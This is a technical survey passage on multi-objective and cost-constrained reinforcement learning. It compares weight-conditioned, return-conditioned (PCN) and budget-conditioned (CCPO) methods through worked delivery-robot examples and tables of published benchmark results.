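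An update cannot search every possible set of weights, so it searches a random sample. The traffic controller draws 128 recorded steps and 16 sets of weights. Pairing every step with every set gives 2,048 targets, and each target uses the best vector found among the 16 sets. Suppose the network has learned about route C under only 10% of the possible sets. A sample of 16 then misses all of those with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, and the update uses a worse vector.

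### The 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues compared the two updates on four tasks, with five runs of each. In the fruit tree task, the agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. In the dialogue task, a restaurant booking system trades success against conversation length. The Super Mario task has five objectives, including progress, coins and avoiding death.

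| Task | Measure | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage ratio | 0.989 ± 0.024 | 0.994 ± 0.001 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Adaptation error | 0.165 ± 0.096 | 0.152 ± 0.006 |
| Fruit tree | Coverage ratio | 0.914 ± 0.044 | 0.987 ± 0.021 |
| Fruit tree | Adaptation error | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| Dialogue | Average score | 2.38 ± 0.22 | 2.65 ± 0.22 |
| Super Mario | Average score | 162.7 ± 77.7 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

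The evidence is strongest for the fruit tree. On Deep Sea Treasure, both updates found nearly the whole convex coverage set, and Yang and colleagues do not report a significant difference between them. They report significant differences at the 5% level for dialogue and Super Mario. But with five runs each, the means and standard deviations in the table yield significance at that level only in a one-sided test.

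In the fruit tree task, the envelope update also needed fewer sampled weights than the scalarised update to reach the same adaptation error. Both methods were close to optimal on a tree with 32 fruits and did worse on one with 128.

These tasks could not show whether either method misses points in concave regions of the frontier. Yang and colleagues adjusted the treasure values in Deep Sea Treasure to make its frontier convex, and they built the fruit tree so that every fruit is best for some set of weights. When Röpke and colleagues later compared six methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose frontier has concave regions, envelope Q-learning had the largest error.

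### Keeping every undominated vector

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, can find policies in recesses. It uses no weights during learning. For each state and action, it stores a set of vectors and deletes only those that another stored vector dominates. If an action always leads to the same next state s′, its set is

S(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ND(all vectors in S(s′, a′) for every action a′),

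where ND removes the dominated vectors, and the reward vector r is added to each vector that remains. At the depot, the robot would keep all four routes, including D, which convex hull value iteration would delete.

These sets can become very large. In the earlier example with 30 crossings, the set for the starting state would contain more than a billion vectors. A neural network with a fixed number of outputs also cannot easily represent a set whose size varies.

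Following a policy that achieves a chosen vector is also difficult. The agent takes an action whose set contains the vector, subtracts the received reward and cost from that vector, divides by γ, and looks for the result in the next state's sets. This works if actions have deterministic outcomes and learning has finished. During learning, the stored vectors keep changing, and the closest match may belong to a different policy.

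When outcomes are random, a robot can fail to follow its plan even if every stored vector is correct. In the earlier example, the main road leads to a clear or a crowded street with equal probability. Without discounting, the plan to drive fast only if the street is clear has the vector (3.5, −0.5). After the main road earns its reward of 1, the remainder is (2.5, −0.5). On the clear street, driving slowly gives (2, 0) and driving fast gives (4, −1). On the crowded street, they give (1, 0) and (5, −4). None of these matches the remainder, which is the average of (4, −1) and (1, 0). A robot that chose the closest vector would drive slowly on both streets and earn 2.5 on average instead of 3.5. To follow its plan, it would have to remember which vector it had chosen for each possible street.

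A weight-conditioned network avoids this problem for any policy at a corner of the frontier. With λ = 1.8, fast driving scores 2.2 on the clear street and slow driving scores 2. On the crowded street, fast driving scores −2.2 and slow driving scores 1. The robot therefore makes the right choice on either street with the same weight. But no weight would make it follow a policy in a recess of the frontier.

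### Continuous actions and later methods

Both Q-learning updates compare every action in the next state, which is impossible if the action is a steering angle or a motor torque. Actor–critic methods avoid this comparison by using a second network, the actor, to propose an action. Yang and colleagues used an actor–critic version of their method in some of the Super Mario experiments. PD-MORL, which Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras published in 2023, also trains a single weight-conditioned network and extends the approach to continuous robot control.

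*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes MOPPO, a weight-conditioned version of PPO. The actor and the critic both receive the weights, which usually change from one episode to the next. The critic estimates a value for each objective. The method uses these values to calculate an action's advantage on each objective, which is how much better the action did than expected, and then combines the advantages using the weights.

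Suppose an action earned 3 more reward and incurred 1 more cost than expected, so its advantage is (3, −1). At weights (2/3, 1/3), the combined advantage is 1.67 and training makes the action more likely, while at (0.2, 0.8) it is −0.2 and training makes the action less likely. Unlike the envelope update, MOPPO does not search the values learned for other weights. PPO also learns from recent episodes of the current policy, so it cannot freely reuse old experience under new weights as Q-learning can.

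Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, try to improve how envelope Q-learning explores. They argue that a single agent covers the combinations of states, actions and weights poorly, so they run many agents in parallel and assign each one a different range of weights. On the fruit tree with 128 fruits, they report a coverage ratio 22% higher than the original method's, compared with 12% higher for PD-MORL. This test has the same limitation as the 2019 one, since every fruit is optimal for some weights.

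### Turning a weight into a budget

A weight-conditioned network does not accept a budget directly, but a designer can search for a weight that meets it. The search relies on the fact that with optimal policies, a higher penalty weight never leads to a higher cost. Suppose policy 1 is best at λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight, λ₂. Then

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₁ is at least as large as C₂. The designer can therefore start with one weight whose policy exceeds the cost budget and one whose policy stays within it, and repeatedly test the weight halfway between them.

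For the robot with a budget of 3, a weight of 0.5 gives a cost of 6 and a weight of 2 gives a cost of 2. The midpoint, 1.25, also gives a cost of 2, and the next midpoint, 0.875, gives a cost of 6. The search converges to a weight of 1, where the cost jumps from 6 to 2 without passing through 3. The designer can meet the budget with the same mixture of B and C as before: for each delivery, the robot uses a weight just below 1 with probability 1/4 and a weight just above 1 otherwise. The robot should keep the chosen weight for the whole delivery, because redrawing it at every step would produce a different policy with different totals.

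The network also predicts a cost for each weight, and the designer can use these predictions to choose a starting weight. The final choice should be based on the cost measured in episodes, since a network can predict the right score with the wrong cost. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 4, running 400 episodes at a weight gives a standard error of 0.2 for the mean cost. Halving a weight range of 1.5 eight times narrows it to about 0.006 and takes 3,200 episodes, with no further training.

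Trained networks do not always respond to the weights as optimal policies would. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested MOPPO on three video games with three objectives each. They trained 30 agents per game and ran the best one at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. For each objective, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and its return, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return.

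| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.874, 0.733, 0.695 |
| Battle arena game | 0.520, 0.737, 0.056 |
| Snake | 0.959, −0.160, −0.655 |

With three objectives, even an optimal agent may have a correlation below 1, because the other two weights also vary. But if one weight rises and the other two keep the same ratio to each other, an optimal agent's return on that objective cannot fall. A correlation of −0.655 is therefore hard to explain without a failure of training, although de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward. The objective concerning the snake's death had a correlation of 0.959. A search over weights might therefore work well for one cost and fail for another in the same network.

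The usual scores did not reveal these failures. In Snake and the battle arena game, an ordinary PPO agent that never received the weights had a higher hypervolume and expected utility than MOPPO. In the battle arena game, its hypervolume was 1.330 out of a possible 1.331, while MOPPO's was 0.365. The ordinary agent was therefore better on nearly every objective, so there is little reason to use the weight-conditioned agent there.

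If realised cost rises and falls as the weight increases, bisection can settle on a poor weight. The designer can instead test the network at 50 weights, discard the dominated policies, mix the two policies whose costs lie just above and below the budget, and check the mixture on new episodes.

Demirel and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to search the weights while a simulated mobile network is running. Their controller chooses how much data to pack into each transmission, and its two objectives are the data delivered and the radio resources used. Throughput was highest when the weight on data delivered was about 0.34, and fell at higher weights as more transmissions failed. Because throughput is not one of the two objectives, it need not move in only one direction as the weight increases, so a search that repeatedly halves the range of weights could fail even with optimal policies.

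In one test, the controller had to maximise total throughput while delivering one type of traffic with 99.99% reliability. The optimiser updated the weights every second and met the reliability target for 94% of a two-minute simulation. The same network had fewer failed transmissions than a specialist policy trained for reliability, and about the same throughput as one trained for throughput. This suggests that one conditioned network can match specialists, but the task had only two objectives and a simple choice at each step.

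The weight can also depend on the state. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to choose the weights at every step for a fixed weight-conditioned controller. In the paper's grid worlds, the controller balances achievement, energy and safety, while the second network learns only to keep the agent alive for as long as possible. The second network outperformed all the fixed weights tested. The paper also proves that the loss compared with the best possible policy depends on how closely the controller's existing behaviours can reproduce that policy, since changing the weights cannot produce an action that the controller would not take under any of them.

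If the safety budget is fixed, a designer can leave safety out of the weights. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that first explores using only safe policies, without any weights for the other objectives, then uses the recorded data to plan for whatever weights the user chooses. The theory guarantees that the safety constraint holds during both exploration and planning, so the user can change the weights without searching again for a safe setting. Each new set of weights still requires new planning, whereas a weight-conditioned network can respond immediately.

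## Can one network be told which return to aim for?

With a weight-conditioned network, a designer has to search for a weight that produces the desired cost. A return-conditioned network takes the desired outcome as an input, such as a reward of 8 and a cost of 2. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) developed this idea for tasks with a single reward. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), by Reymond and colleagues, extends it to several objectives, so that one network can reproduce many trade-offs. The approach works well when the same actions always lead to the same totals. When chance affects the totals, the policy can incur a far higher cost than the user requested.

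### Learning from relabelled episodes

PCN begins by acting at random and storing complete episodes. It labels each step with the reward and cost that followed and the number of steps left. Suppose the delivery robot completes route B in three steps, for a total reward of 8 and a cost of 2:

| Action taken | Reward and cost of this step | Label: reward and cost from here on | Label: steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
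| Take the main road | 3, 0 | 8, 2 | 3 |
| Cut through the yard | 1, 2 | 5, 2 | 2 |
| Drive slowly | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1 |

The network receives the state s, the steps left h and the remaining totals R, and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a step with recorded action a is

−log π(a | s, h, R).

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Training is ordinary classification, with the action as the class. It is more stable than Q-learning because the correct answer for a stored step never changes, whereas a Q-learning target moves whenever the network's estimates change.

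To use the trained network, someone enters a target, such as a reward of 8 and a cost of 2 in three steps. After each step, PCN subtracts that step's reward and cost from the target and reduces the number of steps by one. After the main road, the target becomes a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 in two steps, which matches the second row of the table. The robot always takes the action with the highest probability.

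### Asking for slightly more

A network that only repeats old episodes cannot improve on them, so PCN explores by setting targets slightly above the returns it has already achieved. It picks an undominated episode at random, chooses one objective, and raises the target for that objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated episodes.

Suppose the robot has found route A (cost 0, reward 2), route C (cost 6, reward 12) and a poor route with cost 4 and reward 7. The three rewards have a standard deviation of about 4.1. Starting from the poor route, PCN might set a target of cost 4 and a reward anywhere between 7 and 11.1. If one of these attempts produces route D (cost 4, reward 9), PCN adds its steps to the dataset and can base later targets on D. PCN can find D even though no penalty weight selects it, because PCN doesn't use weights.

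The dataset holds a fixed number of episodes, and PCN deletes the lowest-scoring ones as new episodes arrive. An episode's score falls with its distance from the nearest undominated episode, and PCN doubles this penalty if many other episodes have similar totals. If PCN kept only the undominated episodes and there were few of them, exploration would mostly produce near copies, and the network would learn a narrow range of behaviour.

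### The 2022 experiments

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two methods that also try to find the whole frontier. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of separate policies, each with its own weighting of the objectives. MONES uses evolutionary search to learn a distribution over network parameters, and each sample from it is a policy. The table shows the mean ε-indicator over five runs. This metric is a worst-case distance from the frontier, so lower is better.

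| Task | PCN | Radial Algorithm | MONES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.667 ± 0.000 | 0.687 ± 0.222 |
| Minecart | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.596 ± 0.889 |
| Crossroad | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.408 ± 0.039 | 0.660 ± 0.200 |

In this version of Deep Sea Treasure, the ten-point frontier is concave, so weighted scores favour its two ends. The Radial Algorithm found only those two points. PCN's standard deviation is the largest possible for five non-negative results with a mean of 0.039, so four runs must have recovered the whole frontier and one must have missed part of it.

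Minecart's three objectives are to collect each of two ores and to save fuel. The cart can hold 1.5 units of ore, and most of PCN's policies filled it with different mixtures of the ores. The other methods found few of these mixtures and used more fuel. PCN's hypervolume was 198, compared with 124 for each of the others.

In Crossroad, the agent sees an image-like view of a junction and decides when to switch the traffic lights, trading the number of cars that get through against waiting time. PCN's policies dominated those of the other methods across nearly the whole range, except for the policy that never switches the lights, which every method found. PCN had a hypervolume of 540, compared with 466 for the Radial Algorithm and 429 for MONES.

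A fourth task, Walkroom, tested how the methods scale to more objectives. The agent walks through a grid with between two and nine dimensions, and each step reduces that dimension's objective by one unit. The number of policies the Radial Algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the researchers could not run it with more than five. MONES matched or beat PCN on the ε-indicator with up to four objectives, probably because PCN missed a few points. With five or more, MONES did much worse than PCN.

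These results show that one network can store many trade-offs, including those that weights miss, but they do not include a comparison between PCN and weight-conditioned networks. Röpke and colleagues later tested PCN against envelope Q-learning, a weight-conditioned method, and PCN did better on Deep Sea Treasure but worse on the other two tasks.

### When a lucky episode becomes a target

PCN treats the totals of one episode as if the same behaviour would always produce them. Suppose the robot can earn a reward of 8 in two ways. The main road always costs 2. A short cut costs 0 half the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 5. The main road is the better policy, since it earns the same reward at a lower expected cost.

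Suppose the robot tries each option 100 times. The dataset contains 100 episodes with a cost of 2, about 50 with a cost of 0 and about 50 with a cost of 10. The episodes with a cost of 0 dominate all the others, so the apparent frontier is a single point with reward 8 and cost 0. Every recorded episode with those totals took the short cut, so a user who requests that point gets the short cut every time, with an average cost of 5.

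More data would not help. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data, the network learns

π(a | s, target) = β(a | s) × P(target | s, a) / P(target | s),

where β is the policy that collected the data. For the target of reward 8 and cost 0, the short cut has probability ½ × ½ / ¼ = 1 and the main road has probability ½ × 0 / ¼ = 0.

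PCN's pruning makes the problem worse. PCN first deletes the short-cut episodes that cost 10, because they lie furthest from the apparent frontier, and this removes the evidence that the short cut is risky. It deletes the main-road episodes next.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the same failure in a small gambling task. One action always returned 1, while another sometimes returned 1 but averaged −2.5. A third of the recorded episodes with a return of 1 came from gambling, so a network conditioned on that return can be expected to gamble a third of the time and average 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. In their experiment, the network's best average return, after tuning the target, was −0.02, whereas always taking the safe action would have returned 1.

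*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between how success is defined in training and what the evaluator measures. This fits the robot example. If the aim were to maximise the chance of a delivery with no cost, the short cut would be the right choice, because it succeeds half the time and the main road never does, but a cost budget limits the average cost instead.

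### Changing the target or repeating the training

A user who requested a reward of 8 and a cost of 2 would get the main road, as long as its episodes were still in the dataset. But in some tasks no target gives the right behaviour. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, and the data contain the good action only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.1, successes with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all episodes, and successes with the bad action also make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A network given success as its target therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of episodes, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%. With failure as the target, it chooses the bad action almost every time.

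PCN takes the highest-rated action instead of sampling, so a small difference in the data could change which action it picks. If the good action made up 9% of the data instead of 10%, PCN would always choose the bad one.

PCN also keeps collecting new data with its improved policy, but this may not correct such errors. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeatedly collecting data and retraining need not lead to the best policy when outcomes are random. In its example, the agent must reach one of two places in a single step, and the action that matches the requested place works 60% of the time. The best policy always takes the matching action. The repeated procedure instead settles on taking it 60% of the time, which succeeds in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of episodes. Even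 if training starts from the best policy, the first round lowers its success rate to 52%.

Taking the highest-rated action would fix this example, because the matching action has the higher probability. It would not help the robot on the short cut, where the network gives the wrong action a probability of 1.

### How much randomness is tolerable?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for tasks with one reward. Suppose each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε, an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the recorded episodes have the requested return. With unlimited data, and if the agent reduces its target by each reward it receives, the average return falls short of the target by at most

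ε (1/α + 2) H².

With ε = 0.001, H = 10 and α = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible total of 10. If only one episode in a thousand has the requested return, the bound rises to about 100 and guarantees nothing. Targeting both a reward and a cost makes α even smaller, because fewer episodes match both numbers than match either one.

In a deterministic task, ε and the bound are both zero, so a return-conditioned network can be exactly right, but it may still need an impractical amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with four states in which the useful returns occur in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes. For H = 20, that is one in ten billion. A method that learns values for individual steps only needs data that covers each step, because it can combine the good parts of different episodes. Return-conditioned learning generally can't do this,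 because it evaluates each action by the total return of the episode it came from.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that repeated training with these methods gives nearly optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Their proof for an unlimited number of training rounds requires extra conditions or a small amount of random action in every policy. In less deterministic environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a sudden change in performance. Their results cover small models with exact learning, so they do not show how close to deterministic the environment must be for a neural network to behave nearly optimally.

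### Labelling steps with averages

The obvious fix is to label each step with an expected return instead of the return of one episode. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues note that the 2019 proposal for upside-down reinforcement learning already recommended this for random environments. The difficulty is deciding which episodes to average. The short-cut episodes alone average to the correct label, reward 8 and cost 5, but averaging all 200 episodes gives a cost of 3.5, which is not the expected cost of either route.

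Paster and colleagues prove a condition for choosing the groups. An agent can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The target "took the short cut" meets this condition, but "cost 0" does not, because the short cut normally goes well only half the time, yet it went well in every cost-0 episode that used it.

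The ESPER method learns groups of episodes with competing neural networks. One network assigns each episode to a group, and another uses the group to predict the next state. Training rewards the first network for groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises it for groups that help predict the environment's response. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains a return-conditioned network as usual.

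In the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum return of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.70 for a strong value-based method. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the five million recorded steps brought ESPER's results closer to its targets but did not improve ordinary return conditioning.

ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results vary with the training settings and the groups it finds. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that these groups can still carry information about random outcomes that the agent can't reproduce. Its own method also conditions on a learned summary of the future, but tries to separate the agent's influence from the environment's randomness. ESPER's tests used a single reward. For the robot, each group would need accurate averages of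 both reward and cost, and average cost is hard to estimate when accidents are rare.

### Continuous actions and epidemic control

The original PCN chooses from a list of actions. *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes et al., 2022) extended it to continuous actions by replacing classification with regression. The network outputs a number for each part of the action, and training minimises the squared difference from the recorded action. This can fail when two different actions lead to the same totals, because the squared error is smallest at their average. For example, if a robot can pass a parked van equally well on the left or the right, averaging the two actions steers it into the van.

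In a model of Belgium's first COVID-19 wave, a PCN agent decided each week from May to August 2020 how far to reduce contacts at work, at school and during leisure. Its two objectives were fewer hospitalisations and fewer lost social contacts. PCN's frontier almost completely dominated 100 policies that each kept restrictions at a constant level. In some cases, it had over 20,000 fewer hospitalisations for the same loss of contacts.

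The plotted frontier consisted of totals from individual stored episodes, so they also ran the policies repeatedly and compared the averages with the requested totals. With each objective normalised, the average gap was 0.007 in a deterministic version of the model and 0.024 in a random one, equivalent to about 1,059 and 3,633 hospitalisations. (The paper prints the two hospitalisation figures in the opposite order, but only this order fits the gaps.) Randomness more than tripled the average error, although the frontiers from the two versions had almost the same hypervolume.

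The errors stayed fairly small because an action's weekly outcomes are similar, so the agent can correct for a slightly bad week. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues also added small random noise to the labels during training to make the network less likely to memorise single episodes. Neither later correction nor noise would help much with the robot's short cut, where one event adds 10 to the cost. Many safety costs, such as those from collisions, also come from single events.

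A policy can also match its target and still behave badly. Some policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out, and infections were rising when the simulation ended. Their hospitalisation totals looked good only because they left out the later patients.

### Larger problems since 2024

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) tested PCN on a model of the Nile. The agent sets monthly releases from four dams for 20 years and balances four objectives, including irrigation in Egypt and Sudan and hydropower in Ethiopia. PCN reached 10% of the hypervolume of EMODPS, an evolutionary method designed for reservoirs. GPI-LS, which chooses weights adaptively, reached 68%. PCN found more policies than GPI-LS, 51 compared with 41, but they covered a narrower range of outcomes.

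The comparison with EMODPS was uneven because PCN and GPI-LS each had 200,000 steps, or about 830 complete episodes, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation simulates all 240 months, EMODPS used 24 times as much experience. But GPI-LS had the same amount of experience as PCN, so a lack of data alone cannot explain PCN's result. Different runs of PCN also found different parts of the frontier, which suggests that PCN explores too little by aiming only slightly beyond the returns of known episodes.

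Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that PCN replaces much of its dataset as it discovers better episodes, which makes training unstable. The undominated outcomes can also become too numerous to store, as in the earlier example with 30 crossings. Their version of PCN keeps only outcomes that share benefits fairly among groups, and it outperformed the original in planning transport lines for Xi'an and Amsterdam, particularly with many groups. This fairness rule doesn't suit a reward–cost frontier, because it treats the objectives as interchangeable. A designer could still shrink the dataset by dropping episodes whose cost far exceeds any budget under consideration.

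### Unattainable targets

A user can ask for totals that no policy achieves, such as a reward of 12 at no cost. The formula for the ideal network then divides zero by zero, so the data do not determine an answer. A real network still outputs an action, which depends on how it extrapolates from similar targets. The robot might take route A, which has the right cost, or route C, which has the right reward, or switch between them midway and do worse than either. PCN gives no warning that it cannot meet the request. Because of this risk, PCN changes only one objective at a time when it explores, and only by a limited amount.

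A target can also become unattainable during an episode. If the robot aims for a cost of 0 but takes the short cut, which has a cost of 10, subtracting that cost leaves a target of −10. No recorded episode has a negative cost, so from then on the network's input is unlike any in its training data. PCN never lets the number of remaining steps fall below 1, but its update has no similar limit for the remaining cost.

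A user can't request a mixture of routes B and C as a single target either, if no single delivery has the mixture's average totals. Instead, the user has to pick one of the two routes' targets at random at the start of each delivery. If a user requests a point below the frontier, the network may match it instead of finding a better route. For example, if the user asks for a cost of 4 and a reward of 7, and the dataset contains such a route, the robot may take it even though B earns more and costs less.

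A safer procedure is to choose targets only from the totals of stored undominated episodes, run the network many times on each target, and plot the measured averages. In the road example, the target of reward 8 and cost 0 would then be plotted at its true cost of 5. The user would know not to rely on that target, but the main road would be available as an alternative only if pruning had not already deleted its episodes.

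## Can one policy obey any cost budget without retraining?

A return-conditioned network needs targets for both reward and cost, and the user may ask for a pair that no policy can achieve. A budget-conditioned policy takes only the budget d and should earn as much reward as possible within it. If it did this perfectly, running it at every budget would trace out R*(d) with no further training. In simulated robot tasks, some trained policies have come close to obeying new budgets, mainly when those budgets were near the training budgets or within the range of the recorded data. There is much less evidence that they earn the highest reward possible at each budget.

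### Adding the budget to the state

The simplest approach is to add the budget d to the network's inputs and train with an ordinary multiplier method, changing d from episode to episode. Yao and colleagues tested two versions of this, based on the learning algorithms SAC and DDPG. They trained the agents at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. In the Car-Circle task, a simulated car earns reward for driving in a circle but must stay inside a region smaller than that circle. On this task, the two versions exceeded their budgets by an average of 12.2 and 14.5.

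A network trained on only three budgets can behave correctly at 20 and 40 but do almost anything at budgets in between, such as 30, because it was never trained on them. The optimal penalty multiplier also changes with the budget. For the delivery robot, it is 3 at a budget of 1, 1 at a budget of 4, and 0 above 6. If all budgets share one multiplier, training pushes the robot towards the same trade-off at every budget.

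The agents also did badly at the budgets they had trained on. On Car-Circle, the SAC version's average violation was 12.2 over all the test budgets and 12.7 over the new ones alone, so it must have been nearly as large at the training budgets of 20, 40 and 60. Yao and colleagues suggest that three budgets were too few for the network to learn to tell them apart, particularly for robots with many sensors and joints.

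### Training over a continuous range

Training an agent at many budgets narrows the gaps between them. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) does this with a constraint on reward instead of cost. The agent must reach a minimum reward at the lowest possible cost, which traces the same trade-off. The policy, value estimates and multiplier all take the minimum reward as an input, so each target can have its own multiplier. The multiplier also varies with the state, because the method tries to meet the target from every state the robot visits, not just on average.

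They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, on rough ground. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was motor power plus a penalty when the legs hit each other or the body. During training, they drew the target speed at random between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. They also trained a specialist policy for each of five speeds. The table gives the average cost in watts over four seeds.

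| Minimum speed (m/s) | Conditioned policy | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 142 | 127 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 188 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 253 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 361 | 143 |
| 0.6 (outside the training range) | 774 | – |

The conditioned policy met every target up to 0.5, overshooting by at most 0.05, but its cost at 0.5 was about 2.5 times that of the specialist. Bohez and colleagues explain that different speeds require different gaits, whereas the single network mostly changed its stride length. At 0.6, the longer stride made the legs collide, the cost more than doubled, and the robot fell short of the target by 0.04.

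The specialists were not optimal either. Those for minimum speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 had higher costs than the one for 0.3, even though a policy that walks at 0.3 also satisfies the lower minimums.

Fixed penalties did worse across the range. With the heaviest of four penalties, the robot stood still at every target. With the lightest, it exceeded targets of 0.5 or less by 0.27 to 0.42.

### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

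Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), by Yao and colleagues, aims to cover a range of budgets while collecting data at only a few. It first learns how each action's value depends on the budget, then uses those values to work out good behaviour at budgets the agent has never tried.

CCPO splits each value estimate into two lists of numbers. One list, ψ(s, a), depends on the state and action, and the other, z(d), depends only on the budget. Their product gives the estimate:

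Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d).

Reward and cost each have their own pair of lists. Suppose z(d) is (1, d) for cost, and the list for driving fast over a certain crossing is (2, 0.5). The predicted future cost is 2 + 0.5d, or 12, 22 and 32 at the training budgets of 20, 40 and 60. The same formula gives 17 at a budget of 30, without any data from that budget. A network that simply takes d as an extra input has no such structure for making predictions between training budgets.

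The second step finds the best probabilities for each action at a given budget. CCPO maximises expected reward, subject to an expected cost of at most d and a limit on how far the probabilities may move from the current policy. The solution has a known form:

q(a | s, d) ∝ π_old(a | s, d) × exp((Q_R(s, a | d) − λ Q_C(s, a | d)) / η).

Here Q_R and Q_C are the estimates for reward and cost. The numbers λ and η come from a convex problem with two unknowns, which can be solved separately for each budget. A larger η keeps q closer to the old policy.

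Suppose the delivery robot's current policy chooses equally between route B (cost 2, reward 8) and route C (cost 6, reward 12), and η is 1. Solving for λ at three budgets gives:

| Budget | λ | Probability of C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 3/4 | 5 |

The robot needs no new deliveries for any of these, because the value estimates for B and C are the same throughout.

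The third step trains one network to reproduce the calculated probabilities. CCPO samples many budgets, computes q for each, and raises the probability that the network gives to actions drawn from q. This is supervised learning, with a limit on how much the network may change at each budget in one update. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the three steps need more computation than a multiplier method, because training repeatedly solves the convex problem.

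### What the violation bound assumes

Yao and colleagues also bound how far CCPO can exceed a budget between its training budgets. With a chosen level of confidence,

expected cost − d ≤ z_α B(p) K σ √M / N^β(p).

N is the number of training budgets, M is the length of the lists, and K limits the size of the entries in ψ. The constant z_α depends on the confidence level, while B and β depend only on p, which is defined below. More training budgets tighten the bound. If β were ½, for example, going from 3 budgets to 12 would halve it.

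The bound assumes that the true values split exactly into the two lists, that each entry of z(d) is a polynomial of degree p in the budget plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of at most σ, and that the training budgets are evenly spaced across the range.

The second assumption is doubtful for a frontier with corners. For the delivery robot, the value of an action that leads to the depot is R*(d), whose slope changes abruptly at budgets of 2 and 6. A polynomial rounds off those corners, so its errors are systematic rather than random. The bound also leaves out errors from the supervised step and does not cover reward. A designer cannot calculate it for a real task without knowing σ.

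### The 2023 test of CCPO

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated robot tasks. In the Circle tasks, a ball, a car or a drone followed the rules described above. In the Run tasks, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earned reward for speed and incurred a cost for crossing a boundary or going too fast. They trained and tested CCPO on the same budgets as the two simple versions, with five seeds.

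They also compared it with a baseline called interpolated specialists, which used separate policies for budgets of 20, 40 and 60. For a budget of 30, the baseline averaged the outputs of the policies for 20 and 40. Each entry gives average reward, then average violation.

| Task | CCPO | Budget in state, SAC | Budget in state, DDPG | Interpolated PPO | Interpolated TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
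| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.59 | 774 / 5.32 | 763 / 2.81 | 638 / 3.11 | 699 / 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.60 | 332 / 12.18 | 449 / 14.48 | 440 / 9.09 | 461 / 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.32 | 694 / 13.24 | 735 / 19.62 | 393 / 0.45 | 381 / 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.23 | 356 / 8.66 | 245 / 11.33 | 399 / 9.46 | 462 / 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.13 | 616 / 8.47 | 595 / 23.69 | 636 / 5.16 | 630 / 0.22 |

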